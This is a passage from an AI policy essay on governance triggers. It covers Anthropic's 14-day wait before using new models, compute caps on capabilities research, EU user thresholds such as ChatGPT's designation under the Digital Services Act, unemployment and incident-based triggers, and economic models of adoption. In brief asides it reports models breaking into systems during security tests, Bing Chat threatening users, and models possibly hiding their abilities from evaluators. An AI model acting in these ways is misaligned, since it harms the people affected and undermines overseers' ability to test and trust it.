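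This rule is close to a complete governance trigger because it has an indicator, an action and a condition for lifting the action, though Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. But the condition is only that time passes, so the company can start using the model on day 15 whatever its researchers have found.

Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

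Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days delays progress by:

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

| Speed of research with the new model compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
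| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period has little effect when models improve gradually and a larger effect when a new model is much better than the last. If each of Häggström's six generations doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would delay research by 42 days in total and the 90-day wait by about nine months.

Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, is more favourable and thinks a 14-day wait would limit the "recursive" part of self-improvement. Amodei argues that the wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next one and gives people more time to study the new model. The extra time is useful if researchers can find serious problems in two weeks, but the incidents during security tests suggest that some take longer to notice.

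Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the postponement let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For a single model, this delay is at least three times as long as the 14-day wait.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Reece quotes them as wanting "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would rise as safety techniques improved. Reece concludes that Amodei is more worried about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more worried about how far it advances. A limit on speed applies even while models are fairly weak, but a limit on capability has no effect until a model comes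 close to it, and can then stop development until safety techniques catch up.

### What counts as improving capabilities?

A speed limit also requires a definition of the research it restricts. A developer could describe a project that makes a coding agent more reliable as safety work, product development or capabilities research, and all three descriptions might be accurate.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Restricting the computing power used for "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress. It should still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

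A definition of capabilities research that covered everything an AI company does would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it would let companies use their remaining computing power for safety research, and because serving outside customers spreads access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They also care little about work that uses hardly any computing power, which might become a weakness if researchers or AI agents find important improvements through small experiments.

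In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose using such a definition to cap the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share from about two-thirds to a fifth. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough and want governments to use it to prepare a longer-lasting policy.

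In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic record-keeping would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%.

A compute cap of this kind applies whatever a model can do, so it is not a capability trigger by itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) connects caps to capability triggers by defining pacing as control over when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Somebody has to specify that level, which brings back the measurement problems that a compute cap avoids. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers may turn to a flawed version unless somebody works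 out a better one first.

### Should companies set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more to the source of these proposals than to their content. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere. But Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei published the September essay, and Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit the company and that it can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. The history of Anthropic's safety policy partly supports the second claim.

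Amodei responds to doubts of this kind by proposing outside evaluators who would check whether companies kept their promises. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one. An evaluator on a similar salary would depend on the same funders as the company. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

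By November Amodei had largely conceded the point about enforcement. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defected could put the public at risk. He asked for a law that would make evaluators compulsory everywhere. Such a law would give evaluators a legal right to be at the companies they evaluate, which METR does not have at Anthropic.

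A law would not automatically make evaluators financially independent of developers. A public agency could address this by charging developers a fee, then choosing and paying the evaluators itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, works in roughly this way. It is funded by fees from the banks but hires its own examiners. The agency could also bar evaluators from working for a company for some years after inspecting it, although that would make it harder to recruit people in such a small field.

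An evaluator's independence depends as much on who controls the evidence as on who pays, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings showed. Under Amodei's November principles, companies would share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". If only the evaluators see it, the public has to trust people whose access depends on the company's cooperation. Regulators who also see it can check the evaluators' conclusions and act on them without asking the company.

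## Adoption and impact triggers in law and economic policy

The European Union already has an adoption trigger that applies to an AI chatbot. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU takes on extra duties. ChatGPT's search function passed that level in 2025, and the duties will apply by January 2027. Triggers based on AI's economic effects are still only proposals. However, the United States has used unemployment figures to extend unemployment benefits automatically since the 1970s, and these extensions have often started late.

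### Forty-five million users

The threshold of 45 million users equals 10% of the EU's population. Lawmakers explain in the Act, as published by the Council of the EU, that a service of that size may have a disproportionate impact on society. The European Commission must designate any such service as "very large" and must lift the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. The rule therefore has every part of a governance trigger, including a condition for lifting the action.

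A person counts as a user if the service showed them information at least once in the period, even if they have no account and never click on or buy anything. Someone who uses both the app and the website should count once where possible, and companies may leave out bots if they can do so without tracking people. Each company calculates its own six-month average and publishes it twice a year.

The Commission has not set a single method for counting active recipients. Garot notes in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the minimum visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Whether a company exceeds the threshold can also depend on who is counted. The fashion retailer Zalando estimated its number at about 30 million, based on outside sellers' share of sales, because the Act covers only those sellers' listings. The Court of Justice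 of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen those listings, so the Commission could count all 83 million.

In two other cases, the same court gave the Commission a year to set a single method for everyone. The Commission has appealed. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had made this work a lower priority.

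The method hardly mattered for ChatGPT because its numbers rose so quickly. The first two figures below come from Search Engine Land, the third from Kroet (2025), *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*, the fourth from Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Six-month period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
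|---|---|
| Report before March 2025 | 11.2 million |
| To March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| To September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Figure cited at designation, August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| To September 2026 | 185.6 million |

If ChatGPT search's average user count grew at a steady rate between March and September 2025, it passed the 45 million threshold around mid-April. OpenAI published the September figure on 21 October, and the Commission said the next day that it had begun an assessment. It designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, 314 days after the figure appeared. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the company four months to comply. The duties will therefore start more than twenty months after ChatGPT search crossed the threshold, and it already had four times as many users as the threshold requires.

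Using a six-month average adds some further delay. At its mid-2025 growth rate, ChatGPT search would have had about 67 million users in the latest month by the time its average reached 45 million. To address this problem, the Act lets regulators ask fast-growing services for more frequent figures.

Designation can go much faster. The first companies had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023, and *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) records that Amazon received the Commission's preliminary findings five days later. The Commission designated the first batch of services on 25 April, 67 days after the deadline. Those services fitted the law's categories better than ChatGPT did. The Act defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT often answers without searching at all. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search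 engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's conclusion that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission presumably spent some of the 314 days settling that question, and it may designate the next chatbot that crosses the threshold more quickly.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the user figures are for search, while most people know ChatGPT as a chat service. They think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If it does not, the rule will cover ChatGPT's answers when it uses search, but perhaps not the advice it gives without searching.

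OpenAI will have to assess risks to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and users' mental well-being, among others, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations. These rules don't stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT, so a designation that later proved unnecessary would cost the company money but not deprive anyone of the product.

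One of the duties addresses a weakness of adoption triggers, which is that a service with hundreds of millions of users can give all of them a new capability in a day. Under the Act, a very large service must assess the risks before it adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission relied on this duty in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into whether X, a very large platform since 2023, had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding the chatbot Grok. The scandal over sexual images had already happened, but the Commission did not need a new law to investigate it.

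### Ten thousand business users

The AI Act sets a much lower user threshold, but crossing it has less effect. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. Most of the criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and benchmark results, but two concern its reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no threshold for that number.

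The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about 0.03% of them. The criterion also includes businesses that can use the model, whether or not they do, so it measures deployment more than diffusion. Any successful developer could meet it soon after launch.

The Commission decides whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Reaching 10,000 users settles only one of the points it must consider. Automatic classification at such a low level would produce a great many false alarms. If the Commission classifies a model, its developer takes on the same duties as the developer of a model above the compute threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

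In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that reach should count even for a model with ordinary capabilities. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that always leans slightly against some policy might sway very few of its users, but with 100 million users even one in a thousand is 100,000 people. The model doesn't have to be especially capable to have this effect. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but think its milder harms are "almost certainly materialising right now".

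This is a good reason for a reach trigger, though the Act's duties fit it only partly. Evaluations could look for political or cultural bias, but protecting a model's parameters from theft would not reduce it. The legal basis is also unclear. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, but under one of its recitals a significant market impact due to reach is enough. Röttger and colleagues consider their reading legally feasible.

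They leave out harms from AI in general, such as labour market disruption, because the Act regulates particular models. Ten chatbots that each held a tenth of the market could together affect employment as much as one dominant chatbot, yet each might stay below a reach threshold. A trigger for job losses therefore has to measure effects across the economy rather than the reach of each model.

### Tiers of unemployment

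Anthropic (2026) proposed such a trigger for the United States in its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June. It has three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as the main indicator because the rate is regularly measured and widely understood.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs faster | Investment accounts for every American, insurance against lower wages in a new job, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers |
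| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for people who have used them up, help for the worst-hit industries, rules that slow displacement at firms |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes to pay for it, with universal basic income among the ideas to study |

The first tier describes an economy that looks normal, so its measures do not really depend on a signal. Anthropic argues that the investment accounts must start before disruption is visible because they need time to grow. At a real return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in twenty years but only $1,280 in five. Anthropic also wants states to modernise their benefit systems in advance, since many states took months to pay emergency extensions during the pandemic.

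The higher levels need more work. American unemployment has reached 10% only three times since the Second World War, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. A government that waited for the second tier would have done nothing extra in the recessions of 1990 and 2001. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933, and a country could spend years between the two. Anthropic sells AI and would have to follow any rules on the pace of the technology, so a legislature should probably check the company's levels before adopting them.

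The unemployment rate also counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose 95 people have jobs and 5 are looking for one, and then five more lose their jobs to AI. If all five look for new ones, unemployment doubles to 10%, which is Anthropic's second tier. If they all stop looking, it rises only to 5.3%. Under the framework, governments should therefore also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

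Alex Bores, the New York State legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, put signals of this kind at the centre of his "AI Dividend", which he proposed in April 2026. It would pay out when labour-force participation fell, when wages were compressed, or when productivity grew without job growth. These conditions could detect damage that leaves the unemployment rate unchanged. Each has also occurred without generative AI:

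- Participation fell from about 67% in 2000 to 63% in 2019, largely because the population was ageing. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of that effect.
- "Wage compression" usually means a narrower gap between high and low pay. That gap narrowed after 2020 because the lowest-paid Americans got the fastest rises, which is hardly a reason for compensation. A trigger would need to specify falling pay.
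- Productivity grew strongly in 2002 and 2003 while the number of jobs was still falling after the 2001 recession.

### A trigger that often starts late

The Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, shows how an economic trigger works in practice. Americans who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits adds up to 13 more when unemployment in their state is high. Under the rule that applies in every state, the extension begins when:

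insured unemployment rate ≥ 5%, and

insured unemployment rate ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same weeks of the previous two years

The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of the workers whom the insurance covers, averaged over 13 weeks. States can also choose a second rule based on the ordinary unemployment rate, averaged over three months:

unemployment rate ≥ 6.5%, and

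unemployment rate ≥ 1.1 × its level in the same months of either of the previous two years

Under this second rule, the extension grows to 20 weeks if unemployment reaches 8%.

| Recession began | What Extended Benefits did | Congress passed an emergency extension |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | Switched on in a small minority of states | November 1991, after 16 months |
| March 2001 | Switched on in a few states | March 2002, after 12 months |
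| December 2007 | Switched on in few states before 2009, then in most | June 2008, after 6 months |
| February 2020 | Switched on in nearly every state within months | March 2020, after 1 month |

Since creating the programme, Congress has passed seven emergency extensions, in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. It passed the 2008 extension in June, when national unemployment was below 6%, before even the more generous rule would have applied to the country as a whole. States count benefit claims every week, so slow statistics were not to blame for the rule's delay.

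One problem was the insured rate, which leaves out people who never qualified for benefits and people who have used them up. It can therefore fall when people run out of benefits without finding work. In 2009 it peaked at about 5% nationally, while the ordinary unemployment rate reached 10%. Only about a dozen states had adopted the second rule before that recession, partly because a state normally pays half the cost of the extension. Many others adopted it after Congress agreed in February 2009 that the federal government would temporarily pay the full cost.

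The comparison with earlier years is meant to stop the programme from running permanently in states where unemployment is always high, but it also ends the extension when a slump lasts. If unemployment rises to 9% and stays there for over two years, it is no longer 10% higher than before. Congress let states look back three years instead of two from the end of 2010, but the programme still ended in almost every state during 2012, when national unemployment was still around 8%.

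This formula would work badly for slow job losses from AI. Suppose unemployment rises by 0.3 percentage points every year. When it reaches 6.5%, up from 5.9% two years earlier, the ratio is 1.102 and the extension begins. By the time unemployment reaches 6.7%, the ratio has fallen to 1.098. The extended benefits would stop after about four months, while unemployment was still rising.

A trigger based on recent changes would do no better. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send people money once the three-month average of unemployment rose half a percentage point above its low over the previous 12 months. Her rule would have reacted early in past recessions, but a steady rise of 0.3 points a year would never trigger it. It also probably gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, since no recession followed.

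Anthropic wants Congress to make the extension automatic and the same in every state, which would replace the differing state rules. To cover a lasting fall in the demand for labour, Congress would also have to drop the comparison with earlier years, or add a higher level at which the comparison no longer applies.

### When the cause matters

The unemployment rate cannot show how much of a rise AI has caused. In April 2020, the pandemic pushed US unemployment to 14.8%. A rule that extended benefits at 10% would have worked as intended, since people who lose their jobs need money whatever the reason, but a rule that slowed the use of AI at 10% would have been useless because AI had not caused the job losses. Anthropic's second tier includes both kinds of measure at the same unemployment level, although Anthropic describes the tiers as responses to AI-driven disruption.

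Governments can therefore provide income support without evidence of the cause. They need that evidence mainly for measures aimed at AI, such as a levy on its use or limits on how fast firms replace people with it.

One way to find out whether AI is causing layoffs is to ask employers. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes six bills that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aim to improve data and expand training. One of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require large employers to report layoffs due to AI. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs.

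Experience in New York gives reason to doubt employers' reports of layoffs caused by automation. In March 2025 the state added a question to the notice that employers must file before a mass layoff, asking whether automation was among the causes. For most of the following year, no employer said yes. Some may have feared bad publicity, and others may not have known. Companies that want to impress investors may instead credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The answers would probably become less reliable if a tax or restriction depended on them.

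Instead of asking, researchers can compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed, as in the studies that found losses among young workers. A recession that hits both groups equally doesn't affect the comparison. But the comparison can exaggerate the damage when people move from exposed jobs to unexposed ones. If each group starts with 100 workers and five move, the exposed group ends up almost 10% smaller than the other, although everybody still has a job. The comparison can also understate the damage if AI reduces employment in both groups, for instance because laid-off office workers spend less in restaurants.

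Wages are even harder to interpret, because average pay changes when the mix of people employed changes. In April 2020, average hourly pay in the United States rose by almost 5% in a single month, mainly because many low-paid people had lost their jobs. AI can instead lower pay without raising unemployment, for example if an employer keeps all its translators but pays them less to correct machine translations. To detect that, a statistics agency would have to track the same people's pay and hours over time and compare them with those of people in work less exposed to AI.

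A trigger for AI-specific measures could require both high overall unemployment and a persistent gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. This would reduce false alarms, but the trigger would go off later than one based on either signal alone. GovAI warns that training and support schemes may already be too slow to expand if AI's effects arrive faster than those of earlier technologies.

### Counting incidents

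Incident reports name a particular event and often a particular system, so attribution can be easier. The EU, California and New York all require developers to report serious incidents, but none of these laws sets a number of reports at which a restriction begins. A legislature could add one. The trouble is that:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports

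A rise in the number of reports may mean more harm or better reporting. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 1,000 reactions produce 60 reports. If a publicity campaign doubles the share that doctors report, there will be 120 reports, and a trigger set at 100 will go off even though the drug is no more dangerous.

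The bias would be worse if the count triggered a restriction, because the developer filing the report would also be the one restricted. It could avoid the restriction by keeping poor records. Anthropic published an account of four break-ins by its models during security tests. A trigger based on incidents per company would count all four against it, while a developer that never checked its logs would have none to report. Fines for failing to report help only if an inspector can discover what the company left out, for example from hospitals, courts, insurers or the company's own staff.

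Some harms are also much more likely than others to go unnoticed. A bank that loses money to fraud will see the loss, but may not know that a model wrote the fraudulent messages. A person whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may never complain. An outage at a power station, by contrast, is hard to miss. A single total of all harms would therefore give too much weight to visible accidents, and a regulator would do better to set a separate trigger level for each kind of harm.

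Incomplete reports can still be useful if they lead to an investigation. In July 1999, less than a year after the United States approved a new vaccine against rotavirus, health officials had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. They recommended suspending its use while they studied the cases. The studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. The officials could act without knowing what share of cases doctors had reported because they knew roughly how often the condition occurred in unvaccinated infants, and many of the cases had begun within a week of a dose.

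AI regulators mostly lack that kind of baseline. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people in a mental health crisis would have come to harm without a chatbot, so 15 reports would be hard to interpret. For deaths or attacks on critical infrastructure, a regulator could investigate after a single credible report and temporarily restrict the system if the developer could not explain what happened.

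## When acting on capability alone is justified

A government needs only modest evidence to require a developer to test a model and report the results, because the burden is small. It needs stronger evidence to restrict the model, because a mistaken restriction deprives people of something useful. Whether a test result is enough depends largely on how much harm the government could still prevent if it waited for evidence from real use. Economists who have modelled this choice disagree, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is harmful.

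### What economic models imply about waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning. The more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage.

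The key assumption is that society learns about the risk just by waiting. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In the numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

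The best policy is then to adopt gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new one improves by 3.8%. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

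Nobody knows the right values for these numbers, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their results. Their example also starts with a new technology that is no better than the old one, so people lose nothing from delay at first. By their formula, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case. Many people already find AI useful, so they would lose something from the first day of a delay.

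In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit and, if the technology is harmful, greater damage. The more widely people adopt a harmful technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second.

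Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If people could learn nothing from use, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm, *p*, was below 25%. But if they can learn from use and reverse adoption, the expected value of adopting fully is:

value = (1 − 4*p*) + 0.9 × (1 − *p*)

The second term is the later benefit, which society gets only if the technology proves harmless, because it will stop using a harmful one. The total is positive for any *p* below about 39%, so a government that put the chance of harm at 30% should allow full adoption. It would expect a loss in the first period, but what it learned would be worth more than that loss.

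When adoption is irreversible, the best initial rate of adoption is less extreme. With the same numbers, a government that put the chance of harm at 20% should start with about 69% adoption instead of 100%, and one that put it at 27% should start with about 45% instead of none. The table shows how the chance to learn changes this rate in Gans's model. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more.

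| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory or as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Capability evaluations are a form of laboratory learning. Gans expects this to work well where the laboratory resembles real use, as with medicines and building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Diffusion triggers therefore suit these harms. This argument does not apply to a model that might help someone make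 a weapon, since the first clear evidence from use could be an attack.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both kinds of learning in their model in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. They look for the policy that gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk.

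That policy caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the firm itself, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The firm may go more slowly, and society does at least as well if it does, because a firm that likes risk will hold back only when it sees a good reason to wait for more information. Under one further technical condition, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. That is useful for governance triggers, because a company that expects a government to back down has little reason to prepare.

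The result does not show where the cap should be, and it assumes that a regulator can measure scale and enforce a limit. It also favours limits that respond to evidence over fixed delays such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, before developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

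### A simple decision rule

A government can compare acting early with waiting by using five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a serious harm will appear, and *L* its size. Early action would avert a share *E* of the harm, and waiting until the harm appears would still allow the government to avert a share *W*. Early action costs *C* for certain, whereas waiting costs *C* only if the harm appears. The expected losses are:

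acting early: *C* + *pL*(1 − *E*)

waiting: *pC* + *pL*(1 − *W*)

Acting early is better when:

*pL*(*E* − *W*) > *C*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the additional harm that early action is expected to prevent. The right side is the loss from a false alarm, multiplied by the probability that the alarm is false.

Suppose *p* is 5%, *L* is 100, *E* is 0.6 and *C* is 1. If late action would avert a tenth of the harm (*W* = 0.1), the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 0.95, so the government should act early. If late action would avert half the harm, the left side falls to 0.5 and the government should wait. Early action is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds about 2% in the first case and about 9% in the second.

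Much therefore depends on *W*, which is low when the warning time is shorter than the response time and when the damage is irreversible. An adoption survey can raise *W* for mass unemployment, but it can barely raise it for an attack by a small group.

The rule assumes that officials notice the harm when it appears, that the measure costs the same early or late, and that a loss of 100 is 100 times as bad as a loss of 1. If a technology becomes entrenched, late action costs more, which favours acting early, but if people learn from use how to design a better measure, *W* rises, which favours waiting. A government especially anxious to avoid catastrophe would act at a lower *p*.

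The rule also assumes that an unnecessary measure stays in force for as long as a necessary one. Suppose officials can recognise a false alarm after an eighth of that time and lift the measure. If the cost builds up evenly, the right side falls from 0.95 to about 0.12, and early action is worthwhile even when *W* is 0.5. An expiry date can therefore justify a measure that would be a mistake if it were permanent. But someone has to keep testing while the measure is in force, so that officials have new evidence when it expires.

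### What an unreliable test does to the result

The value of *p* should reflect the test result and how often such results are wrong. Suppose 5 in 100 new models would cause the harm. The table compares a fairly good test with a poor one.

| Test | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones | 17.4% | 1.3% |
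| Flags 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones | 7.3% | 3.4% |

With the better test, the government should act after an alarm and wait after a clean result, whether *W* is 0.1 or 0.5. With the poor test, the result should not change the decision. If late action would avert only a tenth of the harm (*W* = 0.1), the government should act even after a clean result, because 3.4% is above the 2% break-even point. If late action would avert half (*W* = 0.5), it should wait even after an alarm, because 7.3% is below the 9% break-even point.

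A poor test does not by itself justify waiting. A government that has only a poor test must decide based on what it believed before testing and how well late action would work. If models can hide their abilities from evaluators, a test that finds no dangerous capabilities is less reassuring, and the case for waiting is weaker.

Even the better test would flag 23 of 100 models, and 19 of those would be harmless. Each false alarm could delay a useful product, and the rule can also discourage work that it doesn't directly affect. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Repeated false alarms might also make officials slower to respond to a real one.

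### Compared with what?

Policymakers usually have options besides imposing a restriction or waiting. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that precaution needs a stronger justification when a less restrictive measure could address the same risk.

The decision rule can take account of this. Suppose the chance of harm is 3%. A restriction costs 1 and averts 60% of the harm, better defences cost 0.2 and avert 40%, and waiting to act averts 10%. Compared with waiting, the restriction averts additional harm worth 1.5 and has an expected false-alarm cost of 0.97, so it looks worthwhile. But compared with better defences, it averts additional harm worth only 0.6 and costs 0.8 more, so the government should improve defences and leave the model available. If the chance of harm were 5%, the additional harm averted compared with better defences would be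 worth 1.0, and the restriction would be the better choice.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to keep tightening, so they also want supporters of restrictions to say in advance how far the restrictions should go. AI will not be the last powerful digital technology that people can misuse, so they fear that a response to one danger would permanently expand government power. A governance trigger partly answers this objection because the law specifies the action and the condition for lifting it before anyone is alarmed.

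### Evidence that nobody collects voluntarily

A government that waits for better evidence may never get it, because companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. The paper also quotes legal advice that discourages employees from describing dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

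Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

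They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a national AI institute. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that the largest have already promised to do much of it. They also respond to the fear that process rules will lead to substantive ones, arguing that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Both replies are fairly convincing for large companies. A small developer might find 15 sets of documents a real burden, which is one reason to apply such rules only above a compute threshold. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence on AI with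 the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. The comparison shows that an industry can exploit uncertainty, but not that people who ask for evidence about AI are doing so.

Existing reporting rules would often produce evidence too late. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require developers to report an incident only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may never learn of such harm, because the thief would be running the model elsewhere.

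The same study gives three conditions that together justify raising an alarm before any harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. The theft of a highly capable model could meet all three.

### From acceptable risk to a capability level

A capability level can seem arbitrary unless someone explains how much risk it represents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes first deciding how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a regulator would set a similar limit, work out how a capability could lead to the harm, and set the capability trigger at the level where it estimates the risk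 would exceed the limit.

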